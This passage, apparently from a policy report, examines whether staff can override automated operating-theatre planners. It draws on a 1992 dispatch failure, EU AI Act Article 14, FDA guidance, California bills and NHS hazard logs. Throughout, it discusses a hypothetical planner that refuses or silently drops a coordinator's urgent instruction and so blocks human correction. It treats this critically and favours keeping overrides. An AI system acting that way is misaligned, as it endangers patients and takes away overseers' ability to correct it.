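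The system therefore allocated vehicles poorly, sometimes sending more than one to the same incident or failing to choose the nearest. Exception messages built up faster than staff could deal with them, and the growing lists slowed the system further. Callers still waiting rang again, which added to the work. The inquiry concluded that the computer didn't fail in a technical sense on those first two days. It did largely what its designers had built it to do, but the design depended on unreliable information.

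Staff also had less opportunity to correct it than before. The service had rearranged the control room, so they were working in unfamiliar positions, without their paper back-up and away from the colleagues they had solved problems with. An experienced allocator who might once have noticed that two crews were heading for the same address now had to find the mistake in a growing queue of messages.

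On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to a partly manual method. On 4 November, a programming error brought the system down. The back-up computer didn't take over as intended, so staff returned to paper.

The inquiry examined one badly prepared system from 1992, so it can't show how often modern dispatch software makes such errors. But the way the errors accumulated doesn't depend on the age of the computer. If a system makes ten wrong allocations an hour and staff can correct only eight, the backlog grows by two an hour, even if staff have full authority to override every allocation. Each uncorrected allocation can also make the next one worse, because the system's record of which vehicles are free is now wrong.

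An operating department with three waiting patients is unlikely to reach that point, but one with 52 theatres, like the hospital in Ningxia, might. Before letting a planner assign cases automatically, such a hospital could test it on a past day's data, with some of the observations and theatre times deliberately out of date. Staff would correct the schedule as on a normal shift. If the list of uncorrected errors keeps growing, the hospital should have the planner propose assignments and wait for staff to confirm them.

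## What law and official guidance require

An international aviation rule puts an automated order above an air traffic controller's, but hospital planners have no equivalent rule. The closest laws and guidance mostly protect someone's ability to override a program, and they leave the hospital to decide who that person is.

Suppose the coordinator enters "C first", but the planner rejects the instruction and the screens in theatre and on the ward still show A, B, C. Whether anyone has broken a rule depends on the country, the type of planner and, in Europe and California, the date.

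### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. One of them is human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A high-risk system must reach its user in a form that lets the people who oversee it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
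- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in any particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A planner that refuses "C first" and gives nobody a way round the refusal seems to break the fourth requirement, but its maker could argue otherwise. The verbs in that requirement are alternatives, and a coordinator who can't change the planner's order can still disregard it by phoning the ward and sending for C. In practice, this would leave some staff following the planner's order and others the coordinator's, so a hospital should insist that coordinators can change the planner's list.

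A stop button wouldn't put C first either. It would freeze the list in the order A, B, C, and whether that is a safe state depends on how ill C is.

The planner may also refuse for a good reason, such as that B would miss a start deadline. Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the maker could defend the refusal as a proportionate safeguard. The words "in any particular situation" count against this defence. A planner that warns the coordinator about B and then accepts a confirmed instruction avoids the dispute.

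Article 14 leaves the choice of overseer open. Article 26 gives that choice to the hospital, which must pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, the Act usually requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for hospital schedules, so one coordinator is enough.

### Which planners count as high-risk

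All of this applies only if the planner is an AI system and its use is high-risk. For an operating theatre, both are uncertain.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude simple rule-based programs and some established optimisation methods from the Act's definition of AI. A planner that sorts patients by weight and duration may therefore not count as an AI system, while one that learned its priorities from past schedules almost certainly does. The law could guarantee an override for only one of them, even if both showed the same list.

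Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers programs that classify emergency calls, programs that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| What the program does | Status under point 5(d) |
|---|---|
| Classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders | High-risk |
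| Flags a waiting call as life-threatening, while a person decides what to do | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Reports where casualties are and their temperatures, without ranking them | Covered but exempt |
| Estimates healing times to manage beds | Not covered |
| Schedules medical appointments | Not covered |

The examples don't include operating theatres, and scheduling urgent surgery resembles both emergency department triage and appointment booking. The Commission leaves out appointments partly because they don't relate to life-threatening emergencies, but urgent surgery often does. However, if surgeons have already assigned the urgency classes, triage is complete before the planner starts.

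Point 5(d) most plausibly covers a planner that reads observations and ranks C above A, but not one that only fits already classified patients into theatre time. Leaving the final decision to a coordinator probably wouldn't change this, since the call-flagging program is high-risk even though a person decides.

Point 5(a), on access to essential public services, might also apply. The Commission treats a program that ranks people for limited home-care hours as high-risk because it affects who gets care. Theatre time is limited too, so a public hospital's planner that selects whose operation to postpone could raise the same concern. This is only an analogy, and a hospital would need legal advice before relying on it.

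Staff scheduling comes under point 4, on employment, which covers programs that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. It probably covers a program that gives the hardest cases to the nurses with the best performance scores, but not a rota based on availability and qualifications.

In May, the European Commission began consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and a final version could settle some of these questions.

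A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to RAYVN, a software company, duties for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for high-risk AI inside products covered by their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The later date could apply to a planner that counts as a medical device. In late 2026, coordinators could not yet use Article 14 to challenge a refusal.

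### Urgent recommendations under American guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches the problem by asking whether software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs escape that label. The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and the FDA lists it as final, though it isn't binding. A program escapes if it meets four criteria:

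1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the program.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias grows when people must act urgently. So the FDA doesn't accept the clinician's right to reject a recommendation as a sufficient safeguard when there is no time to check it.

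Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. In the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble or advises on chronic back pain may be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours or advises on acute back pain after an injury is not. By that standard, choosing among patients who need surgery within one hour or eight is very likely time-critical, and choosing among those who need it within 24 hours may be as well.

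A planner could show several possible orders, as the Isala program does, along with the age of each patient's observations. Both would make a recommendation easier to question, but they wouldn't satisfy the fourth criterion if the coordinator had no time to read them.

As in Europe, a planner that only allocates rooms may fall outside the rules entirely, because American law also excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules. A planner that assesses urgency is harder to describe as administrative.

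The obvious remedy for out-of-date observations is to send the planner new readings throughout the day. But the FDA classes a program as a device if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to sell a planner that receives less information about the patients.

The guidance doesn't give the coordinator precedence. If the planner rejects the instruction "C first" on clinical grounds, it directs a professional's judgement and so fails the third criterion. The maker must then meet the rules for devices, but those rules may still allow the rejection, so A may stay at the top of the screen.

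### American bills and laws on overriding

Legislators have tried to protect overrides more directly. Only two of these four measures have become law:

| Measure | Status | Main effect on overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (federal) | Proposed in October 2025 | Would require employers to allow timely overrides and ban punishment for them |
| AB 1979 (California) | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Protects licensed professionals' independent judgement |
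| SB 947 (California) | Signed, in force from 1 July 2027 | Stops employers from disciplining staff on a program's output alone |
| AB 2575 (California) | Passed, then vetoed on 30 September 2026 | Would have banned retaliation and limited one way of blaming staff |

California's AB 1979 comes closest to the case of patient C. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that the governor signed it on 30 September. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement when a decision support system informs a patient's care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that such systems include AI that helps with clinical decisions about the "timing of care". The definition excludes booking, cancelling and rescheduling appointments,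 unless the task requires a professional licence.

Putting patient C ahead of patient A for medical reasons is a clinical decision about timing. So if a Californian hospital's AI planner rejected that instruction, the hospital would probably have to show that a licensed professional could still get C into theatre. If the coordinator isn't licensed, the hospital may have to name a nurse or doctor who can give the instruction.

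The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would go further. It would require employers to let health professionals override decision software's output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers couldn't respond with a dismissal, a bad review or a more burdensome work schedule. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. According to MeriTalk, Markey was concerned about nurses who can't override such software without permission.

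The bill gives this right to every health professional acting within their scope of practice, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between C's surgeon and A's.

It would also ban employers from sharing override data about identifiable professionals, with exceptions for matters such as malpractice cases. That would protect staff from league tables, but it could also make it difficult to work out how often a coordinator's "C first" is right. Hospitals could still review how well the program performs.

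SB 947 offers a narrower protection. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a person must support any discipline or dismissal with evidence beyond an automated system's output, such as a supervisor's review. Suppose a dashboard scores coordinators by how much their overrides raise the planner's cost, and "C first" counts as a 53% increase. A hospital couldn't discipline the coordinator on that score alone.

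### A refused override in an English hazard log

England has no law on overriding planners, but the NHS has two mandatory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both require a registered clinician to oversee the work as clinical safety officer. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, why, how it could harm a patient and what controls reduce the risk. Staff rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then rate it again with the controls in place.

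For a theatre planner, two entries might look like this:

| | Blocked override | Lost override |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The planner refuses "C first" | The planner accepts "C first", then drops it when it replans |
| Possible causes | The coordinator's account lacks permission, or an old deadline for B rules it out | The pin expires, or another user overwrites it |
| Possible harm | C gets worse while waiting 90 minutes | Theatre prepares for C while the ward sends A |
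| Controls | A message naming the conflict, a deputy who can unlock the list, a paper order that prevails | One shared list, an alert before any instruction lapses, a test after each software update |

A lost override may be more dangerous than a refused one. The coordinator notices a refusal at once and can phone someone, but may not learn that an instruction has disappeared until the wrong patient arrives. Relying on staff to check the screen would be a weak safeguard against this, because the coordinator believes the matter is settled.

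To complete the log, the hospital has to consider speed, which the other texts barely mention. If the control for a blocked override is a deputy who can unlock the list, the hospital has to ask how long the deputy takes to answer at night. But the standards set out a process and leave the decision to the hospital, which could record that a deputy responds within 20 minutes and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

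### Who answers for a harmful override

None of these texts contains a complete precedence rule:

| | Who may override | How quickly | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Whoever the hospital assigns | Not specified | Not specified |
| AB 1979 | A licensed professional | Not specified | Not specified |
| Right to Override Act (proposed) | Any health professional within their scope of practice | "In a timely manner" | Not specified |
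| NHS standards | Whoever the hospital decides | The hospital decides | The hospital decides |

They also leave liability largely to other law. Suppose the coordinator accepts the order A, B, C, and C suffers harm during the 90-minute wait. In California, the developer and the hospital can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) explains. But they can try to argue that the coordinator's failure to override the planner was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between their conduct and the harm. A court might reject that argument because it is foreseeable that a busy coordinator will miss something.

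CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) shows that the vetoed bill would have ruled out this defence. According to Holland & Knight, the governor objected that the bill's standard of evidence was impractical and that the labor commissioner would have to judge clinical care. Both objections seem to concern the ban on retaliation rather than the rule on liability. The governor urged legislators to try again.

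The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, are closer to the vetoed bill. If a defective planner harms a patient, a third party's contributing mistake doesn't reduce what the planner's maker owes the patient.

If the coordinator puts C first, C turns out to be stable, and A is harmed during the two-hour wait, A could still sue, because a right to override doesn't make the decision a careful one. Even the Right to Override Act would protect the coordinator only against the employer, and it would allow override data to be used in a malpractice case. The coordinator's best protection is a record, made at the time, of what they saw at C's bedside and whether they checked on A.

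### A right without the time to use it

Critics argue that a right to override can make things worse for staff, because a coordinator who may reject any recommendation is easily blamed for each one they let through, including those they had no time to read. National Nurses United (2026), a union that backed AB 2575, warned that companies could scapegoat the health worker who used the tool. The bill's author told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that employers press staff to defer to these systems, and that staff then risk blame when the advice fails. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert, Walter, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

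The FDA's guidance rests on the assumption that clinicians can't properly review urgent recommendations, which supports the factual part of this criticism. The labour-ward clinicians' two-second answers also support it, since nobody can fairly be held responsible for failing to find an error hidden in the data in two seconds.

Abolishing the right would leave C waiting and the coordinator unable to help. The problem is that people are given responsibility without time to exercise it, which can be fixed. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a planner that leaves the coordinator two seconds to object arguably fails that test. A hospital can log when the planner displayed its recommendation and when staff had to act on it. If the planner showed "A next" one minute before the theatre became free, the log proves that the coordinator had one minute to respond.

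This reply works only if the law or the hospital also limits the blame. An early version of AB 2575 protected staff who overrode approved technology and declared that employers shouldn't penalise those who relied on it in good faith. Doctors' and hospital associations opposed that version, and the governor vetoed the final bill. From January 2027, California will therefore protect a professional's freedom to reject a program's advice, but developers and hospitals will still be able to blame a professional who followed it.
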